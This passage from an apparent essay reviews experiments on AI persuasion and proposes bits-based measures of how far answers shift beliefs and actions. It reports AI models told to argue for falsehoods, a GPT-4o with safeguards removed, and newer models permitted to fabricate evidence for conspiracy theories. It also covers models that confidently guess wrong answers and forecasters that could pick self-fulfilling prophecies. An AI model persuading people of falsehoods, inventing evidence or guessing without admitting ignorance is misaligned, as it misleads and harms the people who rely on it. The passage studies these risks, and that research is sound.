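Trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when feedback exposed the adviser's mistakes. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as the adviser proved itself. In principle, an adviser that is always wrong about a two-option question is as useful as one that is always right, because people can do the opposite of what it advises. But students who never saw the correct answers had no way of knowing that they should.

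### When the truth had an advantage

True answers persuaded more people than false ones in some conversations. In the first conversation of Experiment 2, before the adviser had a track record, it persuaded 88% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 54% when it argued for a falsehood. Students felt confident about the questions in the early conversations but not about the one in the fifth.

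To test whether confidence explained the difference, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments in which the AI adviser disagreed with the participant. They left out conversations where the adviser's record would have revealed whether it was right. True answers persuaded 81% of people and false ones 71%. The estimated advantage of true answers was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident and 17 points for people who had been 90% confident.

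Confidence made people harder to persuade, but mostly when they had been right to begin with. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated chance of talking them into a falsehood fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who had been wrong, the chance of correcting them fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range. A likely explanation is that people who were confidently right often knew something that helped them spot a bad argument. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

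The adviser's ability to argue also affected how many students it persuaded. In Experiment 3, some students saw only a one-line hint that named an answer and gave no reasons. On the last question, hints persuaded 17% of students, compared with 42% for conversations. True answers were more persuasive than false ones only in conversation. On the earlier questions, among students who got no feedback and disagreed with the adviser, true hints persuaded 25% and false hints 32%, while conversations persuaded 81% when the answer was true and 48% when it was false.

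Part of the advantage may come from the AI models conceding when they had to defend a falsehood. They did so in 8% of those conversations, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended the truth. Almost half of these concessions concerned a single question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. Without the conversations that included concessions, the pooled advantage falls just short of statistical significance, but the link with confidence remains.

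Experiment 4 compared AI advisers with human ones, using adults recruited online and OpenAI's GPT-5. Participants were about 90% confident before the fifth conversation. This time, the planned test found a truth advantage. The advantage was clearest for human advisers, who persuaded 65% of people when arguing for true answers and 33% when arguing for false ones. GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%, respectively, a difference just short of statistical significance.

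People did worst when they had to argue for a false answer they had rejected, persuading only 26%. Arguing for something it would otherwise deny may be easier for an AI model than for a person. Jones and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, which found that the advantage of true answers over false ones shrank as the AI advisers became more persuasive.

The models could answer these questions correctly when nobody told them otherwise, so the true answer was also the one they would normally have given. The AI adviser's advantage may therefore come from a model arguing better for its default answer, whether or not that answer is true. If so, the truth would have no advantage when the model itself is mistaken, which is usually the case when an AI system gives a false answer by accident.

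### A quiz with money at stake

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) seem at first to have found a much larger truth advantage in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid people to answer ten two-option questions correctly while an adviser tried to steer them. The adviser was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for each success, and was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer to each question. People chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was true and 46% of the time when it was false.

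People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. Many of those who followed a true answer would therefore have chosen it anyway, while most of those who followed a false one had to abandon a correct answer. To account for this, Liu and colleagues also compared accuracy with that of people who worked alone. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for true answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for false ones.

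These results can support any of three conclusions, depending on how we count:

- **In percentage points,** false answers did slightly more.
- **As a share of the answers that could change,** true answers did more. They corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong, while false ones spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right.
- **In odds,** the two were nearly equal. True answers doubled the odds of a correct answer, from about 2.4 to 1 to 4.7 to 1, and false ones roughly halved them, to 1.2 to 1.

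The results of a second experiment, with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, pointed slightly more towards false advice having the larger effect. True advice raised accuracy by 8.3 points, while false advice lowered it by 17.5. False advice also had the larger effect when measured in odds.

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two research teams therefore comes from the baseline. Jones and colleagues avoid this problem in their main comparisons by looking only at conversations where the adviser disagreed with the participant, so every success is a change of mind. Their finding about confidence may explain some of the remaining disagreement, since people who can answer 70% of a quiz correctly presumably know why some of their answers are right.

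The teams' findings still differ on whether people without feedback learn to rely less on a misleading adviser. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people who stayed at least 80% confident of the correct answer while Claude argued against it went on to follow 61% of Claude's answers, down from 73%. Jones and colleagues found that students without feedback often rejected a confident falsehood but relied on the same adviser just as much later. One possible reason for the difference is that only the people taking the quiz could earn money by being right. Liu and colleagues' warning that a partner's input might not be helpful is unlikely to explain it, because Jones and colleagues gave a similar warning.

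### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale took part. An AI model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated it again. The researchers used an automated fact-check and found that 91% of the theories were false and only 2% were true, so when the AI argued for a theory, it was almost always arguing for a falsehood.

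The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference between the two was still not significant, even though the experiment had more than a thousand participants and so gave a much more precise comparison than Experiment 1 of Jones and colleagues. The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave almost the same result, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9.

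In the first experiment, large changes in belief were more common when the argument favoured the truth, a difference that doesn't show in the averages. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, but in only 7% of those who heard the case for it. Some of this difference could be because the average participant began at 55 and had slightly more room to fall than to rise.

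People also felt they learned more from the model that misled them, rating it 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.1 for the model that argued against the theory. They thought the misleading model's arguments were stronger, too. How informed people feel is therefore a poor guide to whether their beliefs have become more accurate. However, a combined rating across all four experiments favoured the model that argued against the theories, so the preference for the misleading model may not be general.

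Corrections worked well. After the model had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had probably misled them, and a second model rebutted its false claims one by one in a new conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The correction was close to ideal because it came within minutes and the second model had the whole earlier conversation. People who use AI systems seldom get such a correction, or feedback like that in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

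In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims it made when promoting a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the rise in belief shrank from 11.9 points to 4.6. Arguing against a theory remained about as effective as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points. With the instruction, GPT-4o therefore changed belief more when it argued against the theories than when it promoted them, an advantage for the truth that was absent without the instruction.

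Part of the reduction came from the model not promoting the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was told to. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did promote the theory, it still had 64% of its former effect. It could still select suggestive facts and leave out the context, as with the true but misleading vaccine headlines.

The last experiment tested four newer models, again with permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. How far an AI system can spread falsehoods therefore depends partly on what its developer has trained it to refuse.

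### Whether the false claims do the persuading

An argument can use true claims to support a false conclusion, or false claims to support a reasonable one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined the accuracy of the claims. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part in experiments in which 19 AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers compared people's opinions with those of a control group and rated the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims. Most of the positions were opinions about policy, so the study can't show whether true conclusions persuade better than false ones.

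The number of factual claims was a good predictor of persuasion, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 percentage points more agreement. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average set-up. The most persuasive combination made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average set-up made 5.6, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

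The evidence suggests that falsehoods were not what made these models persuasive. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims than when told to use facts and evidence, but it was no more persuasive, and if anything slightly less. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the inaccurate share of claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the set-ups, though, inaccurate claims were also not associated with more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Models that make more claims seem to make more mistakes as well, and people respond to the number of claims.

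The newer models in the conspiracy experiments fit this pattern. When promoting a theory, Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 41% of the time, yet Claude changed beliefs more. If false claims were especially persuasive, we would expect the opposite. The two models differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people respond to anything that looks like a fact because they can't check it during a conversation. The research gives little reason to think that people prefer falsehoods.

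### How often models guess

False answers were common in all these experiments because the researchers asked for them. AI systems also give false answers when nobody asks them to, for instance by guessing when they don't know.

The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many subjects. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model that fails to answer correctly gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

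A rate of 59% means that a model gives wrong answers to 59% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, not to 59% of all questions. If a model with that rate answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, it would guess wrongly on about 24 of the other 40 and decline to answer 16. If it got 90 right, it would give about six wrong answers. The company also chooses its own questions, so neither figure measures how often people get false answers in everyday use.

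The rate can change quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had removed test questions that were public or had become too easy, and added new ones. The later figure of 59% therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models have got worse again.

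These guesses are likely to reach people who can't easily recognise them. Someone who asks an AI system a factual question often doesn't know the answer, and Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage among people with little confidence in their own view. The engineer looking for the leaking valve is in that position, and a confident wrong guess would do more harm than an admission of ignorance.

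### From the experiments to everyday use

The size of these effects outside the experiments is hard to judge. The first three experiments by Jones and colleagues used psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. Their results on feedback might not hold for people who use AI at work and have more to lose from a mistake. Experiment 4 used a broader group of adults but gave all of them feedback, so nobody has repeated the no-feedback result with that group. The other studies recruited adults from the general population, and two of them also found false arguments about as effective as true ones.

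The researchers also told the models to persuade. An AI system that accidentally gives a false answer usually has no instruction to defend it and may withdraw it when a user objects, so accidental errors could be less persuasive than the experiments suggest. But users with no reason to object may never challenge the answer, and Jones and colleagues found that even a bare hint could change some people's minds.

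The size of the effects also depends on the set-up. Jones and colleagues chose questions on which people could change their minds easily and had the adviser disagree with everyone at the end. Confidence shifted by an average of 33 percentage points in their Experiment 1, compared with 5 to 15 in most studies. The comparison between true and false answers is more likely to hold in other settings than the size of either effect.

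Most of the measurements came straight after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on their political opinions remained. False beliefs about a canoe or a conspiracy theory could fade faster or last longer.

People's actions may also differ from their reported beliefs. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by about 24 percentage points. When the AI promoted the theory, that share rose by no more than 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Falsehoods changed what people believed about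 as much as the truth did, but had much less effect on what they were willing to say in public. The experiment measured only stated intentions, because the researchers didn't let anyone publish the posts.

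## Which account should a measure of an answer's influence use?

To find out how far an AI system's answers steer people, we compare what they believe or do after an answer with what they would have believed or done without it. Few of the philosophers in this debate had that job in mind, so it is no criticism of them if their formulas do it badly. A measure that does it well has to meet these demands:

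- It gives equal values to answers that shift a receiver equally, whether they are true or false.
- It works before anyone knows the truth. A company testing a system's forecasts for next year can't wait a year to learn how persuasive they are.
- It covers advice such as "Shut the north, upper, cold valve", which is neither true nor false.
- It gives a contradiction a value that fits what readers do with it.
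- It registers answers that are true but misleading.

| Account | Equal shifts, equal values | Before the truth is known | Advice | Contradictions | True but misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | No | Only for a source that can't err | Only as a sign of something else | Yes (no information) | No |
| Floridi | No | No | No | Yes (zero, by stipulation) | No |
| Carnap and Bar-Hillel | Only if trust never varies | Yes | No | No (the maximum) | No |
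| Truthlikeness | No | Only as an estimate | No | Depends on the version | No |
| Probabilities from real frequencies | Only if the receiver knows them | Yes, given past results | Yes | Yes | Only if the receiver knows them |
| Probabilities from the receiver's beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes, if applied to actions too | Yes | Yes |

An earlier example helps explain the last column. The system truthfully replies that the north, upper, cold valve failed its last inspection, and the engineer concludes that this valve leaks. Any of the eight valves could still be the leaking one, so on the question of the leak, Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures and a truthlikeness measure give the reply the same score as the tautology that one of the eight leaks. Floridi would count the reply as true information about an inspection. None of these scores reflects the engineer's new belief about the leak.

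Real frequencies do better, because valves that fail inspections presumably leak more often. But frequencies show only what a well-informed reader would conclude. If the engineer reads more into the reply than the plant's records justify, a measure based on frequencies leaves out the extra influence. So the measure has to start from the receiver's own beliefs.

### How far an answer shifts beliefs

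Suppose q(i) is the probability the engineer gives to valve i before an answer, and q(i | answer) is the probability afterwards. The size of the shift is

shift = Σ q(i | answer) × log₂ [q(i | answer) / q(i)]

where Σ means that we add up the results for all eight valves. This is the divergence of the new beliefs from the old, also called relative entropy. Baldi and Itti (2010), in *Of bits and wows*, proposed using it to measure the information in a piece of data by its effect on an observer. (According to *Novelty or Surprise?*, a "wow" is the surprise when the probability of a single hypothesis changes by a factor of two.)

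If the engineer gives a probability of 0.9 to whatever the system asserts, A raises the named valve's probability from 0.125 to 0.9. That contributes 0.9 × 2.85, or 2.56 bits. The other seven valves share the remaining 0.1 and contribute 0.1 × −3.13, or −0.31 bits. The total is 2.25 bits. B and C also score 2.25 bits, because the calculation doesn't depend on which valve is leaking.

The 2.25 bits are also the average gain in accuracy the engineer expects from the answer. The engineer expects the same gain from B as from A, because the engineer can't tell from their own beliefs which of them is true.

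### Why it isn't enough to drop the truth condition

A measure that scores every false answer as zero can't reflect B's effect on the engineer, so we have to drop the truth condition, as Carnap and Bar-Hillel did. Their theory still fails because cont and inf depend on the sentence and the list of possible states, not on the reader.

B has an inf of 3 bits for everybody. If the engineer thinks the system picks valves at random, each valve still has a probability of one in eight after B, and the shift is zero. An engineer who gives the system's answers a 0.5 probability of being right shifts by 0.60 bits. One who thinks the system is always wrong, but doesn't know how, crosses off the cold valve and shifts by 0.19 bits.

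An improbable message can also leave people's beliefs unchanged. If the system prints a random six-digit reference number under each answer, any particular number has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing and so carries about 20 bits, but it changes nobody's mind about the leak. Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define surprise so that even rare data produce it only if they substantially affect an observer's beliefs.

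An experiment with AI recommendations shows how much the effect of a fixed message can vary. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how likely the person in each was to be over 21. An on-screen AI assistant then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answers. This produced 60,252 pairs of before-and-after beliefs.

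On average, beliefs moved 7 percentage points towards the recommendation. People who had been nearly certain of the opposite moved furthest, and those who already agreed strongly hardly moved. Kovach and colleagues estimated that "More likely Over 21" stopped having an effect, on average, once someone already put the chance at about 62%. The words and their content were the same every time, so no measure of content could have predicted these differences.

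The researchers could calculate how far people moved without knowing anyone's age. When they separated the AI's correct recommendations from its mistakes, they found the same patterns in both.

Contradictions show the same weakness in content measures. E, "North, not north, upper", has an infinite inf but no settled effect. An engineer who sets it aside shifts by zero bits. One who ignores the conflicting part and gives "upper" a probability of 0.9 shifts by 0.53 bits and becomes more accurate. Another might take "not north" as a correction of "north", give "south, upper" a probability of 0.9, and shift by 1.37 bits in the wrong direction. A measure of influence should report whichever of these happens. (If the engineer also loses faith in the system, that will show up in how later answers affect them.)

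### Two numbers instead of one

The shift can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a person has moved towards the truth. The change in accuracy does show this, but only once somebody knows the truth, so it is sensible to report both. They use the same unit and are closely related. Fallis and Lewis note that the logarithmic measure of inaccuracy is itself a divergence, taken from a distribution that gives the true state a probability of 1.

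| | Answer | Shift in beliefs (bits) | Accuracy change (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "North, upper, hot" (true) | 2.25 | +2.85 |
| B | "North, upper, cold" (false) | 2.25 | −3.13 |
| C | "South, lower, cold" (false) | 2.25 | −3.13 |
| D | "On the north side" (true) | 0.53 | +0.85 |
| E | "North, not north, upper" (contradiction), if set aside | 0 | 0 |
| F | "One of the eight" (tautology) | 0 | 0 |
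| | "The north, upper, cold valve failed its last inspection" (true) | 1.72 | −2.13 |
| | "The north, upper, hot valve has been leaking since Monday" (false: since Tuesday) | 2.25 | +2.85 |

The inspection figures assume, as before, that the engineer ends up giving the cold valve a probability of 0.8. In the last row, the engineer gives the named valve a probability of 0.9. Those two rows show why a "true" or "false" label can't replace the second number.

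Accuracy change also misses some of an answer's influence, even when the truth is known. Suppose an answer leaves the leaking valve's probability at 0.125 but moves all the remaining probability onto the cold valve next to it. The accuracy change is zero because the probability of the true state hasn't changed. But the shift is 2.46 bits, and the engineer is now 87.5% sure of the wrong valve.

On Lundgren's account, B is information but less informative than A. B influences an engineer who trusts the system just as much as A does, so we have to distinguish influence from both information and informativeness.

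Adding up successive shifts in belief can overstate the total shift. Suppose the system says B, corrects itself with A, and the engineer believes each answer in turn with a probability of 0.9. The first shift is 2.25 bits, and the correction is 5.29 bits because it has to overcome a firm belief. These add up to 7.54 bits, but the engineer ends up only 2.25 bits from the start, where A alone would have left them. Accuracy changes do add up, with −3.13 and +5.98 bits giving a net change of +2.85. A report on a long conversation therefore has to state whether it compares each answer with the one before or the final beliefs with those at the start.

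Bits also weigh changes differently from percentage points. Moving someone from 50% to 60% counts as 0.03 bits, while moving them from 5% to 15% counts as 0.10. That weighting seems right for measuring how much evidence the change would take, but not for measuring how many people will change their vote. Worse, a change from 0% to any higher probability counts as infinitely many bits. Researchers who ask the public for probabilities will often get zeros, so they may prefer to measure in percentage points, as Kovach and colleagues did.

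They should also calculate each person's shift before averaging. If an answer moves half its readers from 50% to 90% and the other half from 50% to 10%, the average belief doesn't change, even though each reader's belief has shifted by 0.53 bits.

### From belief to action

A shift in belief need not change what anyone does. If the plant's rules require 95% confidence before the engineer shuts a valve, the engineer leaves every valve open despite B's 2.25 bits. A much smaller shift can change the decision of someone near a threshold. When Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor reports a positive test, the judge's beliefs shift by only 0.13 bits, but the verdict changes from acquittal to conviction. A negative test shifts them by 0.51 bits and doesn't change the verdict, because the judge would have acquitted anyway.

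We can measure changes in action with the same formula, using the probability that the engineer shuts each valve instead of the probability that it leaks. Skyrms's theory already allows for this because, as Martínez explains, Skyrms lists every signal's effects on the probabilities of the receiver's acts as well as on those of states of the world.

Advice should be scored the same way. Suppose that without an answer the engineer would be equally likely to shut any of the eight valves, and that after reading "Shut the north, upper, cold valve" they shut that one nine times out of ten. The shift in action is 2.25 bits. If the engineer follows orders without forming a view about the leak, the shift in belief is zero, so a measure based only on beliefs would miss the influence.

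Even the shift in action doesn't show how much the change matters. Martínez objects that Skyrms's lists use only probabilities and leave out payoffs, and proposes scoring each act from 0 to 1 by how far its payoff falls short of the best available. The same 2.25 bits could lead the engineer to shut a spare valve by mistake, which might score 0.1, or to shut off the cooling water, which might score 1.

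### Why truth still matters

People ask questions because they want the answers to influence them, so a large shift is not a sign that something has gone wrong. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that AI oracles are meant to influence the people who consult them, so this influence is not a fault to remove.

If we judged systems by how little they shift beliefs, the best system would answer every question with a tautology. The engineer who hears A wants all 2.25 bits of its influence, and would want more if the system deserved more trust. B's influence is bad because B is false and the engineer will act on it. A measure of influence that ignores truth is therefore of little use to someone assessing harm unless they also find out which answers were accurate.

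This gives a defender of the veridicality thesis a good reply. Floridi can accept everything said here about measuring shifts, and add that we have been measuring the influence of *content*, some of which is information and some misinformation. The thesis allows us to study how misinformation affects people without calling it information.

I think that reply succeeds, but it limits the thesis. If Floridi allows a measure under which A and B each score 2.25 bits, then the truth condition doesn't affect that measure, only what we call the thing measured. Scarantino and Piccinini, who reject the thesis, could use the same numbers under a different name. So could Carnap and Bar-Hillel, who deliberately left room for other quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one of their examples, the "amount of psychological information for the person P".

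### Answers that make themselves true

So far, the truth has been independent of the answer. The north, upper, hot valve leaks whatever answer the system gives. But for many questions people would like to ask an AI system, the truth does depend on the answer.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. A confident forecast brings in money and effort, and a bleak one drives them away. Suppose that a forecast of 10% would come true if the system announced it, and so would a forecast of 90%. A forecast of 80% would also come true, but only precariously. Each of these values of p satisfies the condition

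P(success | the system answers p) = p

so each would be a correct forecast, and the system has to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues raised the same worry in 2025, that even a purely predictive AI would in effect be free to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to make.

Scoring the system on its accuracy doesn't solve this. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who correctly announces a 10% or 90% chance expects a penalty of 0.47 bits, and one who correctly announces an 80% chance expects 0.72. So the score gives the system no reason to prefer the start-up's success to its failure, and some reason to avoid the forecast that leaves the result most uncertain. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that the usual scoring rules guarantee that honesty is the only best policy only when the prediction doesn't affect the outcome.

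Self-fulfilling answers are awkward for veridical accounts. Suppose the system writes "Your start-up will succeed", the investors believe it, and the start-up succeeds because they do. The sentence is true, so Floridi can count it as information. If the founder had not shown it to the investors, the start-up would have failed and the same sentence would have been misinformation, so its status depends on its influence. Similarly, on Dretske's definition, if announcing success guaranteed it, the probability of success given the announcement would be 1, and the announcement would carry the information that the start-up will succeed, even though it caused the success.

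This means we can't first check that an answer is information and then treat its influence as a separate and harmless consequence. It doesn't refute either philosopher, though. "Somebody is reading this sentence" is also true only when somebody reads it, and that is no objection to the idea of truth.

Heitzig's solution removes the system's choice of answer without limiting the answer's influence. The system reports a range of probabilities set by a fixed rule. In simple cases where a higher forecast makes the event more likely, the range runs from the probability with no forecast to the value we would reach by repeatedly asking for a forecast and announcing it. If the start-up would have a 30% chance with no forecast, repeated forecasts would fall to 10%, so the system would report "10% to 30%". The founder may still lose her investors, since the rule only ensures that the system didn't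 choose that result. Heitzig also acknowledges that the range may leave out other self-fulfilling values, such as 90% here. A variant of the rule includes them all, but its answer is vaguer.

Heitzig also rejects the older idea of asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. The founder will read it, so a forecast of what would happen if she didn't may be wrong about what will happen.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports an experiment in which predictions became more accurate. Participants could take Box B alone or both Box A and Box B. Box A always held $1. The researchers told them that an AI system had predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 if the prediction was Box B alone and nothing if it was both. In one study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each choice. The predictions were fake. The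 "AI" always predicted Box B alone for some people and both boxes for the rest.

The accuracy of these fixed predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds because people in the group with the "both boxes" prediction increasingly took both. They had reason to, since Box B was empty every time. The prediction determined what they would earn, so it could come true even if they didn't believe it. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might have concluded that the AI was learning to predict people.

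In medicine, the same effect could hide serious harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. The hospital uses a model to predict who will survive for six months, and treats only those with the best prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will do worse. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most from it.

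Suppose, for illustration, that when everyone got radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survived for six months. Without treatment, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20%. The gap between the groups has doubled, so the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, even though half of the patients in the fast-growing group who would have survived for six months no longer do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, if a model's probabilities match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, it was useless for their decisions, because it changed no outcomes.

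Measuring the shift in beliefs and the change in accuracy isn't enough to answer questions like these. A hospital that measured both could find that its doctors believed the model and that the model was right, but it would also have to compare how patients fared with and without the model.

The "Scientist AI" design includes a check that makes this kind of comparison, weighing the risk of answering against the risk of abstaining. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The system puts the chance at 55% but withholds this figure because it estimates a 30% chance that releasing it would lead to harm. The decision doesn't depend on whether 55% is correct, and a wrong figure might well be safer to release.

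### What "only provides information" promises

Someone who says that an AI system "only provides information" may just mean that it can't act on its own, for example by moving money, sending messages or shutting valves. That is useful to know, and engineers can check it by looking at what the system is connected to. But the claim doesn't cover what people will do after reading the answers, though the word "information" can make it sound as if it does.

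On a veridical reading, the claim implies that what the system provides is true. Somebody then has to show that it is, and one false answer is enough to refute the claim. Even a system designed for honesty might give one. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" in their 2026 paper to mean calibrated and non-strategic. They say explicitly that an honest system can be mistaken, so it could still tell the engineer to shut the cold valve. Their safety argument doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse correct answers.

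Telling the truth doesn't limit influence either. The prosecutor reported every result truthfully and still doubled the number of convictions. If anything, a reputation for truth increases influence, because people shift their beliefs further when they trust the source. When the engineer's trust rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the shift grows from 0.60 bits to 2.25, whether the answer is true or false.

On a non-veridical reading, where information need not be true, the claim that a system provides information is easy to satisfy but guarantees almost nothing. A system that told 100 engineers to suspect 100 sound valves would provide information in this sense. So would the advisers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues when they argued for answers that the researchers knew to be false. Since anything with meaningful content qualifies, the claim sets no limit on how far a system can sway people,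 or in which direction.

A developer could replace the claim with one that people can test, such as how far the system's answers shift its users' beliefs about a given kind of question, how often those shifts are towards the truth, and what users then do differently. Each measure needs a carefully chosen comparison group of people who didn't use the system. In another of Naito and Shirado's studies, nobody saw the AI's supposed prediction before choosing. When the researchers attributed the contents of Box B to a random process, 15% of people gave up the guaranteed dollar in Box A. When they attributed the contents to an AI's prediction, between 42% and 45% did. Being told that the AI had made a prediction was enough to change what some of these people chose, even though it hadn't recommended either choice.
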